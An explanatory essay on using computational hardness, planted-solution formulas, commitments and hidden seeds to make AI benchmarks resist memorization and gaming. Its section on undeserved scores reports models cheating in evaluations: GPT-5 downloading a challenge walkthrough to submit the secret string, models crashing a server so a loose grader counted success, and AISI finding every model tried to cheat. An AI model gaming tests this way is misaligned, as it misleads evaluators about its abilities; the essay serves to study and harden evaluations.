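# Can computational hardness make AI evaluations resistant to memorization and gaming?

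## How AI tests are memorized and gamed, and what hardness might prevent

A benchmark is a standard set of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides a typical benchmark into input prompts, expected outputs and a scoring function that compares a model's output with the expected one. An item is one test question and the rule for grading its answer. In SWE-bench, a programming benchmark from 2023, an item consists of a bug report from a public software project, the project's code from before the bug was fixed, and a set of tests that pass only once the bug is fixed. The model receives the report and the code, but not the tests, and writes a change to the code.

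Scores on such sets matter well outside research. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, points out that topping a leaderboard brings a developer attention and investment. Developers therefore have reasons to want a high score whether or not their models have become more capable.

The score supports a conclusion about ability only if the model was not trained on the test items. That is hard to guarantee for language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in the training data. Most of it probably begins with web crawls, in which a program follows links and copies what it finds. Blocking the benchmark's own site does not help much. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026),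 people soon copy a new benchmark into code repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets. Developers can filter out exact copies, but reworded items get past filters that look for shared runs of words. Chen and colleagues give the example of "Write a Python function to check if a number is prime", which reappears with a line about being a helpful assistant in front of it.

Test items can also reach a model whose training data includes no page of the benchmark. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, and the new model may learn whatever test items the first one memorized. Testing can leak items too, because an evaluator who tests a commercial model has to send each question to the company's servers, where the company may keep a log.

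Memorization is sometimes obvious. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a base model (one that has completed only the first, general stage of training) that was given a single problem from the coding benchmark HumanEval. The model solved it, then wrote out the next four problems of the test set in order with their reference solutions, including a misspelling of "example" in the original.

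### Four routes to an undeserved score

Contamination can be unintentional. Gaming, a broader idea, is raising a test score without improving the ability the test should measure. The two overlap, and it helps to sort undeserved scores by cause, because a remedy for one cause often does nothing for another.

**Accidental contamination** can happen without anyone trying to cheat. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset of SWE-bench. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the decision. The bugs come from 12 open-source Python projects that many developers use as training data for legitimate reasons, and the human-written fixes are in the same projects. When OpenAI tested models from three companies, each could reproduce original fixes or exact details of problem statements for some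 tasks. Given only a task number and a fragment of the description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the change that a programmer had made years earlier.

**Deliberate training on the test** defeats defenses that rely on goodwill. Benchmark authors often plant a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find and delete the test from their data, but a developer who wants the test in the data can ignore it. Developers can also train on imitations of the test's items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing", as distinct from "benchleaking", where the items themselves enter training. When a computer program writes the items, a developer who has the program can run it a million times and train on the output, which can imitate the test perfectly. This is training on the generator, and none of the training items need to appear in the test.

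Whether a score earned that way is deserved depends on what it is claimed to show. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) counts prior exposure as contamination only when it lets a system reach the score without relying on the claimed ability. Practice on a million logic puzzles does make a model better at those puzzles, so its score remains a valid measure of that skill but becomes much weaker evidence of general reasoning. The paper recommends regenerating items from a published generator when a model has only grown familiar with a template. That seems right for a model that picked up the template from the web, but publishing the generator also gives a determined developer ideal training material.

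**Selective reporting** involves no memorization. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The site let some companies test many variants in private and publish only the best, and the researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Each of the 27 scores may have been an honest measurement. But every measurement contains some luck, and whoever publishes the best of 27 publishes the luck along with the ability. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, as they disclose.)

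**Looking up answers during the test** became possible once models could run commands and browse the web. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its own test logs and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had downloaded a walkthrough of a hacking challenge, extracted the secret string that proves success, and submitted it. Such successes were rare, occurring in at least 0.3 percent of the logs for that benchmark, according to CAISI researchers Hamin and Edelman. Attempts appear to be common. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis of cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time and that searching the internet for solutions was a common method.

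A lookup may return less than the whole answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes search results that reveal only a benchmark's name or question numbers, pages that contain the question's text, and pages that contain the question with its answer. All three can occur regardless of the training data. Even a question written last week is exposed if its solution is online today, so Angulo and colleagues treat lookup as a property of a single test run that no benchmark author can rule out in advance.

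A related problem falls outside these four. On a test that asked models to exploit a particular software flaw, CAISI found that some instead flooded the server with junk until it crashed, and the automatic grader counted this as success. The grading rule was too loose, and keeping the test items secret or writing new ones would not have fixed it.

### A formula with a hidden solution

One example illustrates most of the ideas about hardness. A program randomly assigns true or false to each of *n* variables and keeps the assignment secret. It then generates clauses, each of which joins three different variables with "or", some of them negated, and discards any clause that the hidden assignment makes false. Once it has *m* clauses, it publishes the list, and the task is to find values for the variables that make every clause true.

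With four variables, the hidden assignment might be *x*₁ true, *x*₂ false, *x*₃ true, *x*₄ false, and the published formula might be:

(*x*₁ or *x*₂ or not *x*₃) and (not *x*₁ or not *x*₂ or *x*₄) and (*x*₂ or *x*₃ or *x*₄)

To grade an answer, the tester substitutes the values into the clauses and checks that each clause is true. Making every variable false fails the third clause. Making every variable true satisfies all three, so it earns full marks even though it isn't the assignment the program hid. The grader therefore needs no answer key. Barring programming errors, an answer passes exactly when it is a solution, so a model has no loose rule of the kind CAISI found to exploit.

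The program is a generator, which turns a seed and some difficulty settings (here *n* and *m*) into an item and its answer. The seed is a random value that determines all the program's choices, so seed 17 always yields the same formula and seed 18 almost certainly yields a different one. A formula created together with its hidden assignment is called a solved instance. Anyone who learns the seed can rerun the program and get the solution, so the tester has to guard the seed more closely than anything else.

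Four variables allow only 16 assignments, few enough to check by hand, while 300 allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰. But a problem with many candidates is not necessarily hard, since a good method may not need to check most of them. The theory of computation helps identify which problems are hard.

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on almost all outputs. The standard example is multiplication. Anyone can multiply the primes 7,907 and 7,919 to get 62,615,533, but recovering the primes from the product takes a search. For two random primes of several hundred digits, no published method finishes in practical time on an ordinary computer. Formally, a function *f* is one-way if it meets two conditions. First, a fast algorithm computes *f*. Second, when any fast algorithm is given *f*(*x*) for a random *x* of length *n*, its chance of finding any input that *f* maps to the same output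 shrinks faster than 1/*nᶜ* for every constant *c*. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle the P versus NP question by showing that some problems have answers that are quick to check but no quick method of solution. Researchers have confidence in particular candidates because attempts to break them have failed. One-way functions still matter a great deal for tests because they exist if and only if generators of hard solved instances exist.

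A problem is hard in the worst case if every fast method fails on some inputs, and hard in the average case if every fast method fails on typical inputs drawn from a stated distribution. For example, finding an assignment that satisfies a logical formula is hard in the worst case, assuming P and NP differ. But if a generator picks the formula's three-variable clauses at random and writes only as many clauses as there are variables, simple procedures solve nearly every formula it produces. A tester draws items from a generator and cannot search for the rare hard ones, so worst-case hardness is of little direct use, and the test has to rely on average-case hardness for the distribution its generator produces.

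The remaining tool is the commitment, a published value that fixes a secret without revealing it. Commitments often use a hash function, which scrambles any input into a short string. Before the test, the tester picks a long random seed and publishes its hash. Afterwards the tester reveals the seed, and anyone can recompute the hash, rerun the generator and confirm that it produces the formulas used in the test. The commitment is binding if the tester cannot find a second seed with the same hash, and hiding if nobody can learn anything useful about the seed from its hash. Hiding fails if there are too few possible seeds. For example, if the seed is a number between 1 and 1,000, a developer can hash all 1,000 and see which one matches.

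### New, secret, fixed in advance, hard

People who call a test "uncheatable" may have any of four properties in mind, and an item can have each one without the rest.

An item is new if neither it nor a close variant existed when the model was trained. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) builds a test from Caesar ciphers, which shift each letter of a text a set number of places along the alphabet, so that "ab" becomes "bc" with a shift of one. Fresh text gives an endless supply of new items. The task is not computationally hard, because the prompt states the shift and a few lines of code can then solve it. A new item also need not be secret or fixed in advance, since the tester can make up the text on the spot and post it online.

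Keeping a test secret limits who can see its items. In 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, announced a program that tests models on blind data inside a sequestered environment. But secret items can still draw on published material. Angulo and colleagues describe a private clinical genomics test based on published case reports. Its questions never leaked, but a model may have been trained on every report. Secret items may also be easy, and outsiders usually can't tell whether the tester swapped some of them after seeing the first results.

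A test is fixed in advance if the tester settled it before the results could influence the choice. Researchers in many fields preregister their studies to prevent that influence, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes preregistration as best practice for AI evaluations too. HumanEval has been fixed and public since 2021, so it is now neither new nor secret, and its short programming exercises were never computationally hard.

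Hardness is the amount of work needed to solve an item from scratch. A formula from a public archive of unsolved satisfiability problems may be extremely hard, but it is also old and widely known, and a tester can pick it after seeing how a favored model does on the others. Once a formula has been solved and its assignment is published and included in the training data, a model can copy the assignment, however long a solver would have needed to find it.

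Hardness can enter a test in two separate places. The item itself can be hard, as with a formula that resists every fast solver. Hardness can also protect the machinery around an easy item, for instance by making it infeasible to guess a seed from the questions it has already produced. A Caesar-cipher test with cryptographically strong seeds would still be a test of shifting letters, and a formula that concealed its seed perfectly could still be easy to satisfy. The table compares the four routes with the mechanisms that might block them.

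| Route to an undeserved score | Mechanisms aimed at it | What has to be settled |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental contamination | Fresh items from hidden seeds; secret questions and answers; methods that detect memorization | Whether fresh items keep the same difficulty, and whether detection can tell recall from skill |
| Deliberate training on the test or its generator | Hidden seeds against training on the items; hard solved instances against training on the generator | Whether a trained model finds shortcuts in the generator's output that its designer did not foresee |
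| Selective reporting | Commitments to the test and the model before the run; a public record of every attempt | Who can make a developer register the runs it would rather not show |
| Looking up answers during the test | Items that exist only from the moment of testing; encrypted answers; isolation from the internet | Whether a model can reach the seed, the answer or the grader from inside the run |

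## Creating problems whose answers only the tester knows

A tester who writes a hard question by hand also has to work out the answer. The program in the formula example avoids this by picking the assignment first and then building clauses that the assignment satisfies. The difficulty is keeping the problem hard for everyone else. Programs that can generate such hard problems together with their answers exist if and only if one-way functions exist.

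*On Generating Solved Instances of Computational Problems* (Abadi, Allender and colleagues, 1990) describes the situation as a game. A generator uses a random seed *r* to produce an item *x* and a solution *w*. A solver sees only *x* and wins by giving any valid solution, even if it differs from *w*. In the proof, the items are hard if every fast solver's chance of winning shrinks faster than 1/*nᶜ* for every constant *c*, where *n* is the length of the seed.

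Suppose first that *f* is a one-way function. The tester can build a generator from it:

1. Pick a random string *r*.
2. Compute *x* = *f*(*r*), which is fast because *f* is easy to compute.
3. Publish *x*, ask for any input that *f* maps to *x*, and keep *r* as the answer.

To grade an answer *r*′, the tester computes *f*(*r*′) and compares it with the published value *x*. The items are hard because a fast solver that answered correctly more than negligibly often would be inverting *f* on random outputs, which the definition of a one-way function rules out. For example, if *f* is multiplication, the tester picks two large primes, publishes their product and asks for the factors.

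Now suppose instead that the tester has a generator *G* whose items are hard. Let *g* be the function that runs *G* on a seed, outputs the item and throws the solution away. It is fast because *G* is fast. To see that it is also hard to invert, imagine a fast algorithm *A* that inverts it. Anyone with *A* could solve a published item *x* like this:

1. Run *A* on *x* to get a seed *r*′ with *g*(*r*′) = *x*.
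2. Run *G* on *r*′, which produces *x* again, together with a solution *w*′.
3. Submit *w*′.

The seed *r*′ may differ from the tester's, and *w*′ may differ from *w*, but *w*′ is still valid because *G* only outputs items with correct solutions. This solver succeeds at least as often as *A* inverts *g*. Since the items are hard, *A* must nearly always fail, so *g* is one-way.

Any program that produces hard problems along with their answers contains a one-way function, whether the problems concern logic, geometry or chess. A tester therefore can't avoid cryptographic assumptions by inventing a more exotic puzzle.

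### Hard questions without answers

Impagliazzo's 1995 paper *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* sorts the possible answers to open questions about hardness, including whether one-way functions exist, into five imaginary worlds. In Algorithmica, P equals NP, so any problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. In Heuristica, hard problems exist, but finding one is intractable. In Pessiland, fast programs can generate problems that are hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist. Minicrypt and Cryptomania both have one-way functions, and Cryptomania also has public-key encryption, which lets strangers agree on a secret over an open channel.

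Impagliazzo illustrates the worlds with Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate his pupil, the young Gauss, by posing a problem Gauss can't solve and then showing the class the answer. In Pessiland, Grouse can pose a problem that Gauss can't solve, but he can't produce the answer either. As the second half of the proof above shows, if a program generated hard problems together with their solutions, the map from its seeds to its problems would be one-way, and Pessiland has no one-way maps.

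A tester in Pessiland could still grade a correct answer, but if every model failed, the tester couldn't tell whether the question was hard or had no answer. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam (2020), in *Average-case Complexity Through the Lens of Interactive Puzzles*, prove that if some problem in NP is hard on average (in a slightly strengthened sense), then either one-way functions exist or there are hard-on-average problems in which every question has an answer. So even in Pessiland, a tester could ask questions that are all answerable, though without knowing the answers.

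Researchers don't know whether we live in Pessiland. *Quantum Pessiland*, from August 2026, still treats it as a possible world and examines whether quantum cryptography might fail there too. In 2020, Liu and Pass's *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* linked the question to the natural problem of finding the length of the shortest program that prints a given *n*-bit string within a set time limit. One-way functions exist if and only if, for some fixed polynomial *p*, every fast algorithm gets this length wrong on at least a 1/*p*(*n*) fraction of strings.

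*On the Construction of One-Way Functions from Average Case Hardness* (Livne, 2009) gives evidence that there is no general way out of Pessiland by modifying a generator of hard questions so that it also outputs solutions. Under plausible assumptions, for any fixed polynomial limit on the random bits a modified generator may use, some generator of hard questions has no counterpart that produces similar questions with solutions. The result doesn't settle the matter for NP problems, because the questions in this construction take slightly too long to check. Testers who want items that resemble the problems people meet in practice face a related obstacle. *The Complexity of Generating Test Instances* (Karg, Köbler and Schuler, 1999) describes a proposal by Watanabe to test solvers on random items with certified answers, drawn from a distribution close to the real one. Watanabe showed that some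 NP search problems allow no such items unless randomized and nondeterministic exponential time are equally powerful.

A weaker assumption is enough if the tester may work longer than the test-taker. *Hard instances for satisfiability and quasi-one-way functions* (Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan, 2009) assumes only that fast randomized algorithms can't solve every NP problem in the worst case. For any polynomial time limit, it constructs a generator that produces formulas together with satisfying assignments, and every solver within the limit fails on these formulas more than two thirds of the time. The construction uses the solver to find formulas it fails on. The statement "there is a satisfiable formula of this size that the solver fails on" can be written as a formula. If the solver satisfies that formula, its answer contains both a formula that defeats it and the solution. If it wrongly gives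 up, it has failed on that formula, and the tester can build the solution step by step from smaller formulas of the same kind. This works for infinitely many formula lengths, but the theorem doesn't establish whether any of them are practical. The tester also has to use more computation than the solver, which is difficult when the solver is a leading AI model with a large computing budget.

### Formulas with planted solutions

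We assume from here on that one-way functions exist. Logical formulas are then a safe format, because Abadi and colleagues prove that if any NP problem has a generator of hard solved items, satisfiability has one too. Their construction runs a randomly chosen generator program and translates its output into a formula, so that the solution becomes a satisfying assignment. The tester doesn't need to know which program produces the hard items.

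The random choice makes the items easier on average, but a second theorem shows how to make them harder again. It assumes that every fast solver fails on at least half of a generator's items, though only at infinitely many lengths. If some solver solves many of the items, the tester can run it during generation and discard the items it solves. Each round raises a failure rate of *a* to 2*a*/(1 + *a*), so a half becomes two thirds, then four fifths, then eight ninths. Testers can apply the same idea to planted formulas, whose solutions they already know, by running the best available solver and keeping the formulas it fails on. In practice, this shows only that the remaining formulas are hard for that solver.

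The same paper shows that assuming P and NP differ is probably not enough to guarantee hard solved items. A broad class of proof methods can't derive them from that assumption alone. These are the methods that still work when every program gets access to the same outside source of answers.

The obvious way of planting a solution is still insecure. In the running example, each clause contains three literals (a literal is a variable or its negation). For any three variables, there are eight ways to place the negations, and the hidden assignment makes exactly one of the eight resulting clauses false. The generator picks at random from the other seven. A given variable appears in the form that the hidden assignment makes true in four of those seven, and in the opposite form in three. So anyone can count how often each variable appears with and without negation, and guess that the more common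 form is the true one.

With 300 variables and 100,000 clauses, each variable appears about 1,000 times, roughly 571 times in the form that the hidden assignment makes true and 429 times in the form it makes false. Choosing each variable's more frequent form then recovers the whole assignment almost every time. Abadi and colleagues prove that a number of clauses proportional to *n* ln *n* is enough, where *n* is the number of variables. With only 1,275 clauses, each variable appears about 13 times and the count is right for around 70 percent of variables, which is a good starting point for a solver that improves a guess one variable at a time.

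Fixes have tended to leave other clues to the hidden assignment. If the generator also discards clauses whose literals are all true, the two forms become equally common, but statistics about pairs of variables still reveal the assignment once there are enough clauses. Using only clauses in which the hidden assignment makes an odd number of literals true removes those pair statistics too. But each clause is then equivalent to an equation specifying whether a sum is odd or even, and the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations quickly finds a satisfying assignment.

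Subset sum is also hard in the worst case if P and NP differ, and it has a similar history. The generator picks *n* random whole numbers up to some bound, secretly selects some of them, and publishes all *n* numbers and the total of the selected ones. Abadi and colleagues report that when the bound is large enough, a method based on lattice reduction, which searches for short combinations of vectors, solves nearly every such item.

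### A test that every model fails

Even if a tester avoids all these mistakes and has a generator that is hard in the full cryptographic sense, the test can't tell models apart. That definition of hardness covers every fast algorithm, including one that solves the items honestly. A language model, together with any code it runs, counts as fast because it does a limited amount of computation on each question. If it kept solving even one item in a hundred as the items grew, it would disprove the claim that they are hard. So every model scores zero, including a brilliant one.

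Asking models to discover a rule has the same problem. A pseudorandom function is quick to compute with its secret key. Without the key, no fast algorithm can tell it from a function with completely random values, even after seeing its values on many inputs the algorithm chooses. Such functions exist if one-way functions do. A tester could pick a key, show a model fifty inputs with their outputs, and ask for the output on a new input. Changing the key would make old answers useless. But a model that beat chance would be telling the function apart from a random one, so every model would get about half the answers right if outputs are single bits, and none if they are 128 bits long. Revealing the key would turn the task into routine calculation. Whether the key is hidden or revealed, a somewhat better reasoner wouldn't get a somewhat better score.

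Neither more examples nor a simpler rule would help the model. Kearns and Valiant proved in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994) that some quite simple rules are infeasible to learn if standard encryption is secure. One of their tasks uses RSA, which lets anyone encrypt a number *x* by computing *y* = *xᵉ* mod *N*. Both *e* and *N* are public, but *N* is the product of two secret primes. The learner sees *y* and some powers of *y*, and must predict one bit of *x*, for instance whether *x* is odd.

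A learner can generate unlimited training data by choosing *x*, encrypting it and recording whether it was odd. Yet a learner that could predict this from the encrypted value even slightly better than a coin toss could be used to decrypt RSA messages. Someone who knows the primes can write the rule for telling whether *x* was odd as a modest logical formula, or as a shallow threshold circuit, which is a simplified kind of neural network. So a network that answers correctly exists, but no feasible training procedure finds its weights from examples in general.

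This protects against training on the generator about as well as anything can, since a developer could train on a billion fresh items and gain nothing. But it also makes the test useless for comparing models, because the theorem rules out honest learning too.

An evaluator's requirements are more modest than a cryptographer's but harder to guarantee. Creating an item and checking an answer should take little compute, and a capable model should be able to solve the item honestly with the compute it has. Every shortcut, including one that a model learns from the generator's output, should take at least as much compute as solving honestly. Cryptographers usually make shortcuts infeasible by making every solution infeasible, so they can leave a wide safety margin. An evaluator has no such margin, because a shortcut that takes a tenth of the honest method's compute may already spoil the test.

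### One formula at three sizes

The formula from the introduction, with four variables and three clauses, is so easy that a model answering at random passes 62.5 percent of the time. Each clause rules out two of the 16 possible assignments, and no assignment breaks two clauses at once, so ten assignments satisfy the formula.

With 40 variables and 170 clauses, the tester draws each clause once to create the item and checks each once to grade an answer. There are about 1.1 × 10¹² possible assignments, and a random guess has less than one chance in a million of passing. A model that can't run code has to try a value, follow the consequences, and back up when a clause fails. This is long but manageable, and models that keep careful track should do better, so an item of this size could be useful for testing them. But if the model can run code, an ordinary satisfiability solver finishes in well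 under a second. Even a program that tried every assignment, at a billion per second, would need only 18 minutes.

Going up to 300 variables doesn't fix this. The same blind program would need about 6 × 10⁷³ years, but an ordinary solver doesn't search blindly, and with 1,275 clauses it usually finds a solution within minutes.

The tester can make an item that really is infeasible by picking two secret 1,024-bit primes and writing their multiplication as a formula. The variables stand for the bits of the primes and the intermediate results, and the clauses enforce the arithmetic that leads to the published product. Long multiplication at this size takes about a million small steps, which require roughly four million variables and 18 million clauses. A computer can write the formula and check an answer in seconds. Satisfying the formula means factoring the product, so every model scores zero.

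The tester can look for a useful size between these extremes only by trial and error, because the theory of one-way functions doesn't specify where the boundary lies. A size that suits this year's solvers and models may be trivial next year.

### Puzzles with a known price

Fine-grained complexity is the study of exactly how fast solving time grows for problems that are feasible but slow. Three problems anchor the field:

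- In 3SUM, the solver gets *n* whole numbers and has to decide whether two of them add up to a third. Checking all triples takes about *n*³ steps, and sorting the numbers first brings this down to about *n*².
- In all-pairs shortest paths, the solver gets a network of *n* points and has to find the shortest distance between every two of them. Standard methods take about *n*³ steps.
- In orthogonal vectors, the solver gets two lists of *n* vectors made of zeros and ones, and has to decide whether some vector from the first list and some vector from the second never have a 1 in the same position. Comparing every pair takes about *n*² comparisons.

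For years researchers conjectured that no algorithm could lower these exponents by any fixed amount, but *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) refuted the conjectures for 3SUM and shortest paths. If such a conjecture holds, it gives an evaluator almost what the formula example lacks, which is a minimum amount of computation that every method needs and an honest solver can manage.

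The conjectures concern the worst case, however, and a tester needs random items to be hard. Ball, Rosen and colleagues (2017), in *Average-Case Fine-Grained Hardness*, closed that gap by replacing each problem with a polynomial. For orthogonal vectors with *d* entries each, the polynomial is

*F*(*U*, *V*) = Σ (1 − *u*₁*v*₁)(1 − *u*₂*v*₂) ⋯ (1 − *u_d* *v_d*), computed modulo a large prime *p*,

where the sum runs over every *u* in the list *U* and every *v* in the list *V*. When all entries are 0 or 1, a product equals 1 if the two vectors are orthogonal and 0 otherwise, so *F* counts the orthogonal pairs. But *F* also makes sense when the entries are any numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, and the puzzle is to compute it on completely random entries.

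Random inputs are as hard as the worst ones, because a fast method for random inputs can be used to compute *F* on any input *a*. Someone with such a method can pick a random input *b* and run the method on *a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b*, *a* + 3*b* and so on, each of which looks random on its own. Along this line *F* is a polynomial of degree at most 2*d* in the multiplier, so 2*d* + 1 values determine it, and setting the multiplier to zero gives *F*(*a*). Occasional wrong values can be fixed with extra points and error correction. Since *d* is tiny compared with *n*, this is nearly as fast as the original method. Ball and colleagues conclude that if orthogonal vectors needs about *n*² time in the worst case, then any method that computes *F* correctly on three quarters of random inputs also needs about *n*² time.

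Here nobody plants a solution, so the tester doesn't know the answer in advance, but it can still check quickly because the solver has to submit some of its work. The solver submits a polynomial *R* in one variable, whose values *R*(1), …, *R*(*n*) are the contributions of the *n* vectors in *U*. The tester computes the correct value of *R* at one random point, which takes about *n* steps, and compares. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at so few points that a false one almost certainly fails. The tester then adds up the *n* contributions to get the answer. Computer scientists call such a scheme a proof of work and use simpler versions to deter spam. Ball and colleagues also report a follow-up result that solving many of these puzzles together takes essentially as much computation as solving them separately, so a developer can't save computation by sharing work across a large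 test. A generalization to *k* lists raises the solving time to about *nᵏ* for any chosen *k*.

A version with answers known in advance would be a fine-grained one-way function, which is quick to compute and takes moderately longer to invert. Ball and colleagues found a structural barrier to building one from their results. There are constructions from other assumptions, and *k-SUM in the Sparse Regime* (2023) mentions one by LaVigne, Lincoln and Williams that assumes a generalization of 3SUM is hard on average. Moderate hardness doesn't help much in Pessiland either. *Fine-Grained Complexity in a World without Cryptography* (2025) proves that many popular fine-grained problems become easy on average if ordinary one-way functions don't exist.

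The size of these puzzles is an immediate problem for AI evaluation. With *n* = 100,000, and ignoring smaller factors, an item that takes the tester one second to create and check takes the solver about 28 hours. The ratio is good, but the item consists of some 55 million large numbers, far too many for a prompt, so only a model that can run code could attempt it. Such a model would write a short program and wait for it to finish. Its score would show that the computation had been done, which is the purpose of a proof of work, but would be little evidence of how well the model reasons.

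## Generating fresh problems from hidden seeds

Testers who generate their problems usually choose ones that a good model can solve and rely on the problems being new. They can publish the generator as long as they keep the seed secret until the test, because a model can't have memorized a problem that nobody had produced before. This works only if the generator can produce enough different problems and nobody can guess the seed.

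### From seed to score

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, present generators for 44 kinds of task, from adding lists of numbers to solving Sudoku, and claim more than 10¹⁵ different items for each. A Sudoku item goes through five steps:

1. The tester chooses the settings, such as a 9×9 grid with 41 to 50 empty cells.
2. The program makes random choices determined by the seed. It fills the 3×3 boxes on the diagonal at random, then completes the grid by trial and error.
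3. It empties cells one at a time. After each removal, a solver looks for a second way to complete the grid, and if it finds one, the program puts the digit back.
4. The program writes the puzzle out as text and sends it to the model.
5. A parser finds the answer in the model's response, and a checker grades it.

Some tasks have several right answers. In the N-Queens puzzle, the model must place *n* chess queens on an *n*×*n* board so that none attacks another, and an 8×8 board has 92 solutions. The program lists all the solutions and accepts any of them.

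The solver step limits how hard the items can be. Proving that a puzzle has no second solution usually takes at least as much searching as solving it, so the tester has to be able to solve every item. BeyondBench's logical formulas have at most 12 variables, so there are at most 4,096 assignments to check. A tester who plants a solution and grades by substitution, as in the formula example, can skip the solver step and use much larger formulas.

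Shortcuts in generating problems can cause grading errors. In BeyondBench's graph-coloring task, a model must find the fewest colors needed to give linked points different colors. For some graphs, the published procedure uses an estimate or an upper bound as this minimum. Grading can then accept a coloring with more colors than necessary if the figure is too high, or reject an optimal coloring if it is too low.

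The formula generator also leaves a clue to its hidden assignment. It chooses the negations in each clause at random, and if the hidden assignment makes the clause false, it flips one of the three literals. Each literal therefore agrees with the hidden assignment with probability 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/3, or about 54 percent. Discarding false clauses instead would leave a slightly stronger clue, with 57 percent agreement. The clue isn't needed to solve a formula with 12 variables, but it would matter if a tester used larger formulas.

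O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) deliberately use familiar material in *MATHEMAGIC*. Their program takes sums from GSM8K, a well-known set of school math problems, and changes the rules of arithmetic. The seed determines the sum and the details of the change. Under one rule, the model has to add 5 to every result, so 123 + 10 becomes 138. Under another, it has to reverse the digits of every number before and after calculating, so the same sum becomes 321 + 1 = 322, and the answer is 223. A model that recites the ordinary answer is usually wrong, but about 20 percent of the answers stay the same under the new rule. GPT-5 scored 19.8 percent when it saw neither the rule nor any examples, so testers should treat 20 percent, not zero, as the floor.

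*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) hides a logic puzzle in invented letters, receipts and logbook notes. Its generator creates a consistent set of facts, then derives the clues from them. To prove that the clues allow only one solution, it adds the statement "the intended solution is false" and has a satisfiability solver confirm that nothing satisfies the combination. A second program checks every possibility, and the generator discards any item on which the two disagree. The generator also confirms that removing any single clue would allow another solution, so deducing the answer requires every clue.

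Eisner also tests the grader. A solver that receives all the formal constraints must score 100 percent, and a program that merely copies the story must score zero. A third program, which copies only the facts that the documents state directly, scored 0.737 out of 1 on the measure of recovered facts. A model can therefore earn much of that score without reasoning, and Eisner also reports how often a model gets every fact right and takes the correct action.

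Changing the seed changes the questions, which could make some tests harder than others. O'Brien and colleagues checked this with five sets of 405 items, each set generated from a different seed. With 512 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 averaged 87.7 percent, and its scores on the five sets had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.6 points for sets of that size, so there is no sign that some seeds gave harder tests.

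### The chance of a match

Srivastava and colleagues derive the probability that training data contains at least one item from a test. Let *pₓ* be the probability that a randomly drawn training example is item *x*, and let *q* be the sum of *pₓ* over all the items in the test. A single training example misses the whole test with probability 1 − *q*. If the training data consists of *N* independent draws, they all miss with probability (1 − *q*)*ᴺ*, so the probability of at least one match is

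1 − (1 − *q*)*ᴺ* ≈ 1 − *e*^(−*qN*).

The approximation holds when *q* is small. If all *M* possible items are equally likely and the test contains *n* of them, then *q* = *n*/*M*.

Srivastava and colleagues put the chance that a given item appears in the training data below one in a thousand, because there are 10¹⁵ possible items and fewer than 10¹² training examples. But they gave most models 1,000 items per task variation, so the expected number of matches in a set, *qN*, can be as high as 1, and the chance of at least one match is then 63 percent. The expected number is a better guide to how much memorization could distort the results, because a single memorized item raises the score by at most 0.1 percentage points.

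The bigger weakness is the assumption that all items are equally likely. Suppose a task has 10¹⁵ possible items, a test uses 1,000 of them, and the training data contains a billion examples of the task. If all items are equally likely, *qN* is 0.001 and a match is improbable. Now suppose half of the training examples and half of the test come from the same million popular items. Each popular item has a probability of 0.5 in a million, so the 500 popular test items alone give *q* = 0.00025 and *qN* = 250,000. The training data then almost surely contains all 500.

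Real training data is skewed in this way, and every extra copy of a popular item, exact or reworded, increases *q*. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that contamination is usually more likely than the equal-probability formula predicts.

A hidden seed helps because the tester draws the items independently of the training data. If item *x* has probability *gₓ* under the generator and *pₓ* in the training data, a training example matches a fresh item with probability Σ *pₓgₓ*. This is tiny when the generator spreads its output over many items that are rare in the training data. If a developer has used the same generator to make training data, the probability becomes Σ *gₓ*², the chance that two runs produce the same item. This is at least 1/*M*, where *M* is the number of items the generator can produce, and equals 1/*M* only when all of them are equally likely.

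### Many seeds, few problems

BeyondBench's guarantee depends on that last probability, but Srivastava and colleagues miscalculate it by counting combinations of settings and seeds, many of which can produce the same item. They infer that because each task has more than 10¹⁵ combinations, two different ones produce the same item with probability at most 10⁻¹⁵. However, a program that printed the same puzzle for more than 10¹⁵ seeds would also meet their condition.

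Their own descriptions of the tasks show that this matters in practice:

| Task | Different items claimed | Different questions from the detailed procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi (moving a stack of disks between pegs) | More than 10¹⁸ | About 288, by the authors' own count |
| N-Queens | More than 10¹² | 9, one for each board size from 4 to 12 |
| Subtraction of two numbers | More than 10¹⁵ | About 4 × 10¹², with numbers from minus one million to one million |

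The main text of *BeyondBench* also mentions random starting positions for the disks and optional starting constraints for the queens. These would allow more questions, but the detailed procedures include neither. A model could pass every N-Queens question by memorizing nine published answers, regardless of the seed.

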